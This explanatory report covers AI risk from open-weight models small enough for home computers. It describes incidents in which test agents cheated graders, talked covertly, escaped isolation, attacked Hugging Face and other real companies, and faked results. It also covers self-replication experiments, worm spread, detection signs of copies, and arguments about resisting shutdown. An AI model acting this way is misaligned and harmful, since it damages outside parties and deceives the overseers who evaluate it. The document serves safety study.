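None of these evaluators tested a model small enough to run on a gaming card, so estimates of what such a model can do have to rely on indirect evidence.

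The most worrying evidence is that GLM-5.3 improved without getting bigger. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the later stage in which a developer trains an existing language model for particular kinds of work. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to write attack code was more than twice that of GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately had the model practise finding vulnerabilities, although the title of the company's announcement calls its hacking abilities "emergent". If practice can double hacking ability in a large model, a developer could try the same training on a small one.

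GLM-5.3 also has a lighter version, called Flash. According to Le Fil IA (2026), a French site that publishes AI-written summaries of other outlets' reports, Anthropic got Flash to build a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. Flash may still be too large for a home computer, but the result is some evidence that building an exploit doesn't require the largest model.

Speed would be only a minor obstacle. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a narrow task, which Qwen3.8-27B could write in about 11 hours at 64 tokens per second. The 100 million tokens for the network attack would take 18 days.

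It might not succeed, because small models know fewer facts and do worse on unfamiliar puzzles, and attacks on real networks involve a lot of obscure software and unexpected problems. GLM-5.2, which is nearly 30 times the size of Qwen3.8-27B, got only a third of the way through AISI's attack.

If the general lag of 6 to 12 months applied to hacking, a home-sized model would match Mythos Preview between October 2026 and April 2027. This estimate is very rough, and the true date is probably later because hacking ability seems to spread more slowly than other abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in 2026 the best open models of any size trailed by about four months overall but by six to seven on hacking.

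Fraud is likely to reach home computers sooner. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe says attackers could use adapted open models to run long romance and investment scams with very little supervision. A scammer's model has to be fluent, patient and convincing, but it doesn't have to understand how a browser works internally. A fraudster running many scams on a single gaming card also wouldn't have to explain the activity to a server company.

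### The worst case a year earlier

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make it by training it to be as dangerous as possible. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls this method malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it search the web during training. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text.

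The altered model was still worse than OpenAI's o3 in both fields, and o3 was below the level that OpenAI's safety rules call "High". gpt-oss might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it wasn't far ahead of the best of them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This test was better than measuring the model as released, because attackers can also retrain a model. CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 with its built-in safeguards removed, and AISI did not tune its open models for the tests. Both evaluations may therefore understate what a skilled attacker could do with the same models.

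The conclusion about gpt-oss is now weak evidence about open models in general. In 2025, OpenAI's researchers could not train gpt-oss to the level of o3. By September 2026, GLM-5.3, without any retraining by an attacker, was nearly equal to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release. OpenAI's comparison with other open models could also let the total risk keep rising if it were the rule for deciding on releases, because every release can pass if it is only slightly more dangerous than the one before.

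The evidence since then is weaker for biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, but did not check whether the answers were correct. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biological tasks and refused none of the tasks.

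Biology questions test information and planning, but someone who wants to make a pathogen also has to obtain materials, use equipment and carry out delicate procedures by hand. A model on a home computer can only advise that person. An attack on a computer network can happen almost entirely in software, which the model can operate. A high score on hacking tasks is therefore stronger evidence of danger than a similar score on biology questions.

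### Attackers and defenders

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. With Mythos Preview, they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. An open model can help defenders whom a closed model turns away. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request from the article's author and a team of developers to check their own program for security flaws. Closed models also failed to help Hugging Face, which hosts open models, after an accidental cyberattack from OpenAI, and the company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself.

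Safeguards are hard to design because an attacker and a defender may make the same request. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, but never refused to build an exploit when the request gave no sign of malice. A stricter filter would stop more attackers, but also more of the people fixing the software.

However, equal access does not help attackers and defenders equally. A defender has to find a flaw, write a repair, test it and get every user to install it, while an attacker needs only one flaw that someone has not fixed. noze describes an experiment in which people manually checked 759 crashes found with AI and confirmed only nine zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. Attackers also have to do some of this sorting, but they can stop at the first flaw that works.

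The makers of the Firefox browser publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, and Epoch AI's researchers tested how attackers could exploit that delay. The fix shows where the flaw is, and GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A victim would have had to click once. This is stronger evidence than most simulated attacks because the flaws were in software that people use. It also suggests shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

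By early October, there was no clear sign of the predicted wave of attacks. Blanco reports Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly blamed a serious attack on GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of reported attacks counts against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and victims rarely learn which model an attacker used. If the attacker ran a private copy, no AI company has a record of the conversation.

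Some people also suspect the motives behind the warnings. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, so they gain if governments restrict free competitors. *When guardrails go wrong*, another DeepLearning.AI article, accuses such companies of stepping up their lobbying because open models have almost caught up. This is a good reason to look for evidence beyond Anthropic's tests. AISI has no model to sell, and its results for GLM-5.2 support the same conclusion. CAISI doesn't sell one either, though the US government has its own reasons to worry about Chinese technology. Anthropic may have had a commercial motive for publishing its comparison, but independent testers also found a lag of only a few months.

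### When a capable model is enough

A malicious user supplies the goal, and a skilled user can also make up for a model's limited autonomy. GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 when it worked alone, but an experienced intruder might do that step and then let the model continue. A novice cannot do that, so how dangerous a novice becomes depends much more on how far the model gets without help.

Hacking can also give an attacker some of the access needed for other kinds of harm. A successful break-in may provide passwords, money, private files and more computers on which to run the model. To begin, the attacker needs little more than an internet connection and a target with an unrepaired flaw, whereas someone trying to cause harm with biology needs a laboratory, which even excellent advice doesn't provide.

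These models are therefore capable enough for a user to commit theft, extortion and serious disruption, even if the AI never attacks anything without being told to. The evidence that someone could use them to cause a catastrophe is much weaker. Someone who wanted to shut down a power grid would have to get past people who watch for intruders and can disconnect machines or restore them from backups. The tests do not show whether today's open models could do this, and they give no reason to assume that future open models will be unable to.

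Defenders can download GLM-5.3, run it against their own software and fix the flaws it finds. They couldn't do that with a secret AI on an unknown inventor's home computer. If that AI were better at hacking than every published model, the first sign might be a successful attack. Publishing it would let defenders use it but would also give it permanently to every attacker with suitable hardware. An examiner should test its hacking ability on an isolated network before the inventor decides whether to publish and, if the result is alarming, let the makers of important software use the system first.

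## AI agents that acted outside their tests, and AI that could copy itself

In 2026, AI models taking tests of hacking ability broke into the computers of several real organisations. The tests had given them practice targets to attack instead. The models had the skill for a real attack and enough autonomy to keep working for hours or days. No hostile user was directing them, and their developers had told them only to pass the test.

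### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 capture-the-flag exercises. In each one, the agent had to reach hidden text, called a flag, through one specified flaw. The instructions ruled out every other approach. OpenAI had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from each other.

Many of the exercises are impossible. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models had never solved 198 of them. Agents that got stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave each other messages in a shared software store, and they broke through it to reach the internet.

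Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on this message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, running code on dozens of its servers and taking a limited amount of private data.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had already worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym, and they expected the grader to check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't make that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

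OpenAI blames four patterns of behaviour: cheating to earn a reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. A training run that contributed to the main model involved had reinforced elaborate cheating, which became more common during the run.

The company had also left out many of the protections it gives its public products. It later tested how often a model would attack infrastructure during these exercises, and found that using ChatGPT's instructions and harness could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. It also had not been monitoring the agents' written reasoning. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise what they meant. The company discovered the full extent of the activity only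 after an alert on 19 July.

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them. Their broad account agrees with OpenAI's, but their descriptions of individual agents' reasoning are less certain.

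### Four incidents at Anthropic

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own tests. It described three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and later found a fourth.

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside company. The prompts described a fictional scenario and did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. They also stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In each run, one agent worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

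| Model | What it did | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. | The most serious case. The model disregarded strong evidence that its surroundings were real. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. | It recognised that the company was real but assumed the exercise included it. |
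| An internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated outsiders. | It misread the evidence and concluded that it was using a copy of the whole internet. It stopped once it realised its mistake. |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outsiders' systems after it tried to abandon the task and couldn't. | No more severe than the others, on a preliminary look. |

Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It changed its mind after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 incident with altered evidence. When the researchers made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it behaved much as before. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer outputs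 without the history of the task were much more likely to judge them real.

Anthropic now blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm in order to finish a task. In another of the cases, the internal research model had stopped by itself during the real incident, but it continued the attack in most reruns, so its restraint may have been luck. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

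Meta and Google have confirmed similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### Was faulty isolation the cause?

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos thinks the OpenAI case was more about containment than about a new kind of attacker, and he draws the same lesson from Anthropic's incidents. His article *When AI doesn't know the target is real* argues that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. Anthropic partly agrees and believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated.

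But a configuration error explains only how the Claude models could reach outsiders, not why Mythos 5 continued after seeing so many signs that the outsiders were real. The explanation fits OpenAI's case less well, because OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment through previously unknown flaws. In another case, the UK's AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

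Better isolation would therefore prevent many incidents in laboratories but few on home computers, which normally have an internet connection. Someone who runs a downloaded model also has to supply its instructions, harness and monitoring, and without them the setup is more like OpenAI's test than like ChatGPT.

The models' skill should not have been a surprise. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that earlier tests had shown frontier models finding unknown flaws and taking over realistic networks. One of the investigators was still surprised by the incident and, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it a major warning shot.

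### What the agents were trying to do

Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task, no attempt to hide evidence and no cooperation with other agents in any of the four Claude incidents. These cases show that an AI can do real harm without wanting to hurt anyone or planning to gain power, as long as it has a narrow task, enough persistence and access to something it can damage.

OpenAI's agents were less narrowly focused. Some stopped working on their own exercises and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Others risked failing their exercises so that the rest could learn something. One agent paused after recognising that running code on Hugging Face's servers was unauthorised, then continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Nearly all of this was still aimed at passing the test, but the agents had begun to take on goals that no person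 had given them.

The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their work. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked results, all from small experiments. In the cases they examined, the agents wanted to fool the automatic grader, not the people running the test. This matters when judging the agents' motives, but a false record could still mislead an investigator who had to rely on it.

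Some agents read the message board, wrote that the activity was unethical and left. A few took destructive steps to stop others from transferring private data.

Training could explain the persistence. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a discussion of METR's earlier work on AI agents inside companies, argues that developers reward models for convincing them that a problem is solved. A model trained this way may learn to cheat when it can't find a real solution. Models can reason similarly outside hacking. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 found excuses for fixing prices, which it had earlier called unethical.

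Anthropic could not find a single cause in its training, and its newer models do better. In a recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. The newer models always wrote beforehand that they were in a simulation. They were right, so it is hard to tell what they would have done on the real internet.

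Someone examining a supposed AGI on a home computer could borrow one of Anthropic's new tests, which sets an exercise with no permitted solution, leaves an apparent way out of the isolated network, and checks whether the system gives up or tries to get out. Reading the system's reasoning is not enough, because Anthropic found that one kind of monitor that does this would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor accepted the model's arguments that everything was simulated.

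### What an AI needs in order to copy itself

In every incident so far, the developer could still shut down the computers that ran the model. It could not do that to an AI that had copied itself to other people's machines. Modest hardware matters most in this scenario, because a copy can run only on a machine powerful enough for it.

In July 2023, METR proposed a threat model (a description of how a particular danger could arise) called autonomous replication and adaptation, in which agents acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles. METR's 2024 version, the rogue replication threat model, treats agents that gather resources and evade shutdown as a separate kind of threat. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws on it to describe tasks such a system would have to do, including earning money, acquiring computers, installing copies and keeping them running as conditions change.

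AISI turned these requirements into a set of tests called RepliBench, published in 2025. It has 20 groups of tasks in four areas:

- Obtaining the model's parameters
- Obtaining money and computing power, for example by passing a bank's identity checks or buying time on a cloud server
- Installing a working copy on a new computer
- Keeping the copy there

Getting hold of a closed model's parameters may be the hardest part of copying it, because the developer guards them. An open-weight model can skip that step because its parameters are already public. An inventor's secret AGI would have to copy its own file, but it might have full access to that file on the home computer.

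UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power and struggled to install copies and keep them running.

These scores can make replication look closer than it is. On another RepliBench measure, a model succeeds at a task if any of ten attempts works. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups. But a model with only a 7% chance at each independent attempt would reach 50% on this measure:

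1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%

UK AISI also tested each ability separately, but a real system would need to do everything in order. If it had a 60% chance of completing each of four stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI concluded in December 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

Another experiment seemed to show the opposite. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues had models copy their own parameters to another machine and start a working replica. A 32-billion-parameter model succeeded 70% of the time, but the researchers had given it access to the second machine, so it didn't have to break in or pay for anything. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) weighs this experiment against RepliBench and rates the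 evidence for autonomous replication as speculative and conflicting. Neither RepliBench nor the 2025 experiment showed an AI getting past a realistic series of obstacles and continuing to spread.

### Copying by home-sized models

Experiments in 2026 filled part of that gap by combining a break-in with copying. Palisade Research put language models on a network with a vulnerable server and told them to break in and install a complete working copy of an AI there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B, a model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card, refused in 11 of 59 runs and produced a working copy in 16 of the other 48, or 33%.

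A larger model from the same company, with 122 billion parameters, succeeded in 19% of the runs in which it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, and the version of Opus released nine months earlier succeeded in 6%. Opus 4.6 had no access to its own parameters, so it was installing the larger Qwen model instead.

Palisade also tested whether copies could make further copies. Starting from a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread through a chain of four computers on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help.

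The servers in these tests were easy targets. Each had one simple flaw, no active defences and a suitable graphics chip, and the agent already knew the server's address. Air and colleagues think finding reachable, vulnerable machines with suitable chips would probably be the main difficulty outside the laboratory. Their small models also ran on a data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory. Qwen3.6-27B should fit on a gaming card if compressed to four bits per parameter, but the researchers did not test whether the compressed version would succeed as often.

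A team from the universities of Toronto and Cambridge and other institutions tested how a worm, which is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to the next, would spread through a more varied network. Older worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so repairing the flaws they use stops them. The team's worm used a language model on a single graphics chip to plan a different attack for each machine.

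The network was isolated from the internet and had 33 machines with common real-world flaws. In 15 trials of seven days each, the worm spread to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62%, and its copies made further copies for up to seven generations. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, attribute much of this to a harness that supplied technical information the small model lacked. The worm also exploited three flaws that became public after the model's training ended, by reading about them during the trials.

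In both experiments, people told the AI to spread, so the results are evidence of capability, not of a tendency to escape. Air and colleagues cite a study in which over half of the tested models tried to copy themselves when they had suitable access and were under pressure to keep a service running, but they also report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its own tests. Even if no AI ever tried to escape unprompted, a person could deliberately start a self-copying system and then lose control of it.

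Two leading companies have nevertheless given this ability less weight. Autonomous replication used to trigger stronger safeguards under Anthropic's safety policy, but the 2026 version removed it from the list of triggers. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not affect whether the company can release a model.

### When the number of copies grows

Making one copy is not enough if people remove copies faster than the AI can make new ones. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, adapt an equation from the study of animal populations to this problem. For N copies that work independently,

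change in N during one attempt = N × (κ × q − μ)

The number of copies grows only if q is greater than μ ÷ κ, where q is the chance that a copy's attempt to spread succeeds, κ (kappa) is the average number of new copies each success produces, and μ (mu) is the share of existing copies lost in the time an attempt takes.

Palisade's paper reports that copying took 30 to 60 minutes and that companies typically take about 10 days to detect an intruder. Suppose a copy survives for 10 days, tries once an hour and makes one new copy whenever it succeeds. It gets 240 attempts, so the number of copies grows if more than one attempt in 240 works. If it has to search for a full day to find each possible target, it gets only 10 attempts, and more than one in 10 must work. How easily an AI can find vulnerable machines therefore matters at least as much as how well it can attack them.

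The equation changes if copies cooperate, because each copy's chance of success then rises with the number of copies. Ten copies might be unable to replace their losses, while a thousand could multiply rapidly. Ecologists call this the strong Allee effect, and it also occurs in animals that survive better in groups. OpenAI's agents are some evidence that it could apply to AI, since Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group achieved things a single agent of similar ability probably could not.

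If such a threshold exists, a safety test on a handful of agents could miss the danger from thousands. But defenders might not have to remove every copy, because a group reduced below the threshold would shrink on its own. If the copies work independently, there is no such threshold, and any copies left after a clean-up can multiply again.

Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and do not use it to predict real numbers. In the theory's simple form, the AI never runs short of new machines, and a large group of copies is no easier to detect than a small one. Both assumptions make continued growth look more likely than it probably would be.

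### One gaming card or a server

Hardware requirements affect every term in the equation. Qwen3.8-27B fits on one gaming graphics card, while GLM-5.2 needs about 400 GB of memory even at four bits per parameter, which takes six data-centre chips with 80 GB each.

**Possible hosts.** There is no good count of the home computers that could run a copy. The RTX 4090s that Nvidia had sold by early 2023 are only part of the total, since newer graphics cards and some older ones are also suitable. By contrast, Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres.

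Even if more computers could host an AI, some would be hard to reach. A home router normally blocks connections that the household didn't request, whereas a public server has to accept visitors. But an AI can also use machines that are too weak to run the model. In the worm experiment, copies on such machines sent their queries to a machine with a suitable chip. One gaming computer could therefore support several weaker hosts, though the copies on them would be unable to reason if its owner switched it off.

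**Income.** An AI that rents its computers has to earn enough to pay for them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes an agent that covers its running costs, saves the surplus and buys space for a copy once it can afford to. Air and colleagues put the rent for a single older data-centre chip at $1 to $2 an hour and for two newer ones at $5 to $8. This gives the following monthly costs:

| Model | Hardware | Monthly rent |
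|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | One older data-centre chip | $730 to $1,460 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two newer chips | $3,650 to $5,840 |
| GLM-5.2 at four bits | About six newer chips | $11,000 to $17,500 |

A copy that earned $2,000 a month could pay for the small model and save towards another copy. On the same income, a copy running GLM-5.2 would quickly go bankrupt. But a smaller model would probably earn less, and many identical copies selling the same service would push down its price. Even a legal business can be hard for an AI to run, as the loss-making AI-run shop in San Francisco shows.

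A copy of the AI running on a hacked home computer pays nothing, because the owner pays for the electricity. A gaming card that draws 450 watts continuously uses about 330 kilowatt-hours a month. Hacked servers are also free to the AI, but there are fewer of them and their owners are more likely to employ security staff. Criminals already steal computing power this way to mine cryptocurrency.

Air and colleagues list several signs of a self-copying AI, including large file transfers, unusual use of graphics chips and scans of the network. A compressed model small enough for a home computer is about 15 GB, which is smaller than many video games, so its arrival on a gaming computer might not attract attention. Transferring the 400 GB of GLM-5.2 over a home connection would be much easier to notice.

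Running the model is easier to spot. It takes up most of the card's memory, leaving little for a game, and makes the fans louder. An owner might notice within an evening, although some would just assume the computer was getting old. A company with hundreds of busy chips might overlook one more AI model among those it runs legitimately.

**Shutdown.** A cloud company can close an account and turn off every machine it rents. Removing copies from 10,000 homes would mean reaching 10,000 owners in many countries or getting their internet providers to help. If the model were public, anyone could download it and start again afterward. Barnett warns that with a secret model, governments may be unable to prove to each other that every copy is gone, even if it is.

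*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, examines three things governments could do about a rogue AI that had spread around the world: set off a nuclear-style electromagnetic pulse at high altitude, shut down the global internet, or send specialised AI to fight the rogue one. The first two could do great harm themselves, because they would disable systems that people depend on. In a RAND exercise about a worldwide attack by rogue AI agents, described in *Infinite Potential*, participants playing senior US officials found that they needed to know who was responsible before they could shape an international response. Copies of an AI on private computers in dozens of countries would make it harder to establish who was responsible.

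### Reasons to doubt the scenario

Many home computers are off for most of the day. If an infected computer runs for six hours a day, its copy of the AI does a quarter of the work it could do on a computer that is always on, and has a quarter of the time to spread. But turning the computer off doesn't delete the copy. If the copy starts again with the computer, it loses only the time the computer was off, and the owner may not know it is there.

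Home computers are also scattered and have slow connections, so they are hard to combine into something like a data centre. This matters less for work that divides into separate pieces. Ten thousand home computers running six hours a day could match the agent-hours behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution in about 15 days. But the small models they run might not be capable of work like that, and would have trouble sharing what they learned. These models could still send fraudulent messages or look for weak passwords without much coordination.

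The strongest reason for doubt is that defenders would be hunting the copies with better AI. Models small enough to run at home trail the frontier, so defenders could use frontier models to find and repair the flaws the copies were using, as they already do with other software. The copies would fall further behind unless they could replace themselves with newer models, and each time they communicated with one another, defenders would have another chance to trace them.

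That help might not come quickly. OpenAI had some of the best models in the world and controlled its own computers, yet its agents used their rebuilt message board for 11 days before an alert exposed them. Proper monitoring would have caught them sooner, but few households have any monitoring. Defenders would also need people who hadn't noticed a problem to cooperate, and some would never install the fix.

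## Proposals for capable AI without goals

Every agent in the incidents of 2026 was pursuing a goal, even if it was only a score on a test. A system on a home computer that had no goals and only answered questions might be much safer, however capable it was.

People disagree about whether an AI needs goals to be dangerous. Some hold that a capable enough AI is dangerous largely regardless of what its developers built it for. Others hold that an AI is dangerous only if it wants something, or at least steers towards it. They think a very intelligent system without goals would be more like an encyclopedia that can reason than like a rival.

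Yoshua Bengio has turned the second view into a research programme. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) names three "pillars" of agency: intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, which roughly correspond to capability, access and goals. Bengio and his colleagues argue that people can lose control of an AI only if it has all three, so removing any one would prevent most forms of the danger. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, may be highly intelligent but has almost no affordances.

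Capability still matters on this view, because the paper argues that a more capable agent is more likely to escape human control and would do more damage afterwards. But the three-pillar argument covers only loss of control. The paper also warns that someone could use a system with no goals to design a biological weapon or write propaganda. In those cases the user has the goal and acts on it, so the view that risk depends on capability alone is much closer to the truth.

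### What intelligence implies about goals

Much of the worry about AI goals rests on two claims that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent with almost any level of intelligence can have almost any final goal, that is, a goal it pursues for its own sake. A superintelligent agent could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows some exceptions. For example, a very simple system could not hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

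Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. This is his answer to the common objection that any truly intelligent being would realise that counting sand is pointless. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future suffering except what will happen on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Even if there are moral truths that move everyone who fully understands them, an AI could plan just as well without that understanding.

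The orthogonality thesis is a good reason not to assume that a highly intelligent AI on a home computer will also be kind. It is not evidence that harmful goals are likely, because Bostrom claims only that a highly intelligent agent could have them. The thesis also doesn't imply that an intelligent system must have a final goal at all.

Bostrom's other claim is instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals will have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. Stephen Omohundro had argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives" unless somebody counteracted them. Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading. Most people file tax returns to stay out of trouble, without feeling any urge to do it. For survival, the argument goes like this:

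1. An agent has a goal that extends into the future.
2. If the agent is still running in the future, it can do more to achieve the goal.
3. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown, even if it places no value on its own survival.

Similar reasoning applies to acquiring money and computing power, which help with most goals, and to preventing anyone from changing the agent's goals. But an agent that can copy itself may not care what happens to one copy, and it might change its own goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain.

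The argument shows that an agent would have a reason to resist shutdown, but whether it would resist depends on whether it recognises that reason and what other reasons it has. The argument also depends on its first step, which *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) challenges using Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis. If almost any goal is possible, so are goals with narrow limits, such as translating one page with a fixed amount of computing power. An agent with that goal gains nothing from still running next week.

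Drexler is right that instrumental convergence is less general than it sounds. But it can be hard to tell whether a goal is limited. For example, OpenAI's agents took over other people's servers while trying to pass a test, which sounds like a limited goal.

### How a Scientist AI would answer a question

Bengio and his co-authors have proposed a system called Scientist AI, which is meant to explain the world without trying to change it. The 2025 design combines a world model, which produces theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. A user enters a question X and a possible answer Y, and the system returns the probability that Y is true given X.

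The world model gives each theory a weight:

weight of a theory ∝ how well it predicts the data × how simple it is

The simplicity term halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down. If two theories fit the data equally well but one takes ten more bits to write down, the longer one gets about a thousandth of the other's weight (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

The inference machine then averages the predictions of all the theories. Suppose an owner asks whether a new drug will damage the liver. A theory with 70% of the weight puts the chance at 1%, and a theory with the other 30% puts it at 40%:

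0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 40% = 12.7%

A system that used only the best theory would answer 1%, which is dangerously overconfident. Averaging matters most when the Scientist AI acts as a guardrail that checks what another AI proposes to do. It can block an action that looks harmful under only some plausible theories.

No computer can list every theory, so a neural network has to approximate the average. More computing power should bring the approximation closer to the one correct answer. Bengio and colleagues see this as a major advantage, because they expect ordinary agents to become more dangerous with more computing power. But relying on computing power would be a disadvantage on a home computer, where the approximation would be least accurate. The system could compensate by declining to answer whenever it was unsure, but that would make it less useful.

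### Keeping goals out

A system that only predicts could still acquire goals by accident. Language models learn by predicting what people write, and people have goals, so a model that imitates them well may also imitate their wish to survive or deceive. Most developers then train the model by rewarding answers that people like, which teaches it to influence its readers. Qwen3.8-27B and the other current home models are therefore not Scientist AIs, even when they only answer questions.

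Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montréal, in June 2025 to develop the alternative, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* In the summer of 2026, LawZero published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a long formal argument for the design's safety. The argument relies on two main safeguards.

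One proposal, called contextualisation, changes the training data. If a web page contains the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", the system learns that a certain person wrote it on a certain date, not that it is true. The system treats the sentence's truth as an unknown that might help explain why the person wrote it. Users can then ask what is true rather than what a person would say.

The other safeguard is consequence invariance, which means that nothing in training may reward the system for the effects of its answers. A forecaster trained on whether its published election forecasts came true could improve its record by publishing forecasts that swayed voters. Under LawZero's rules, the system trains on a fixed set of data. The developer may not choose between two versions by comparing their accuracy after release, since that could favour the one that had made the world easier to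 predict.

The system also keeps no memory between questions, so it would be hard for it to carry out a long plan. And a separate program checks each answer before releasing it. It compares the odds of a specified harm if the system answers with the odds if it stays silent:

log(odds of harm if it answers) − log(odds of harm if it stays silent)

The program withholds the answer if the difference reaches a threshold α. The difference measures relative risk, so an answer that doubles the chance of harm adds about 0.7, whether the chance rises from 1% to 2% or from 0.01% to 0.02%.

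The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of the specified harm too far even with the guardrail in place:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The network starts training from random settings. R is the largest share that would be dangerous among possible predictors with about the same overall error. C is the most that training could multiply that share by. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

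Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because a catastrophe would require many mistaken safety judgements that all fit the same plan. If a plan needed 30 independent estimates to err in its favour, and each had an even chance of doing so, only about one predictor in a billion would make all 30 errors. They argue that C should be modest because training never rewards harmful outcomes.

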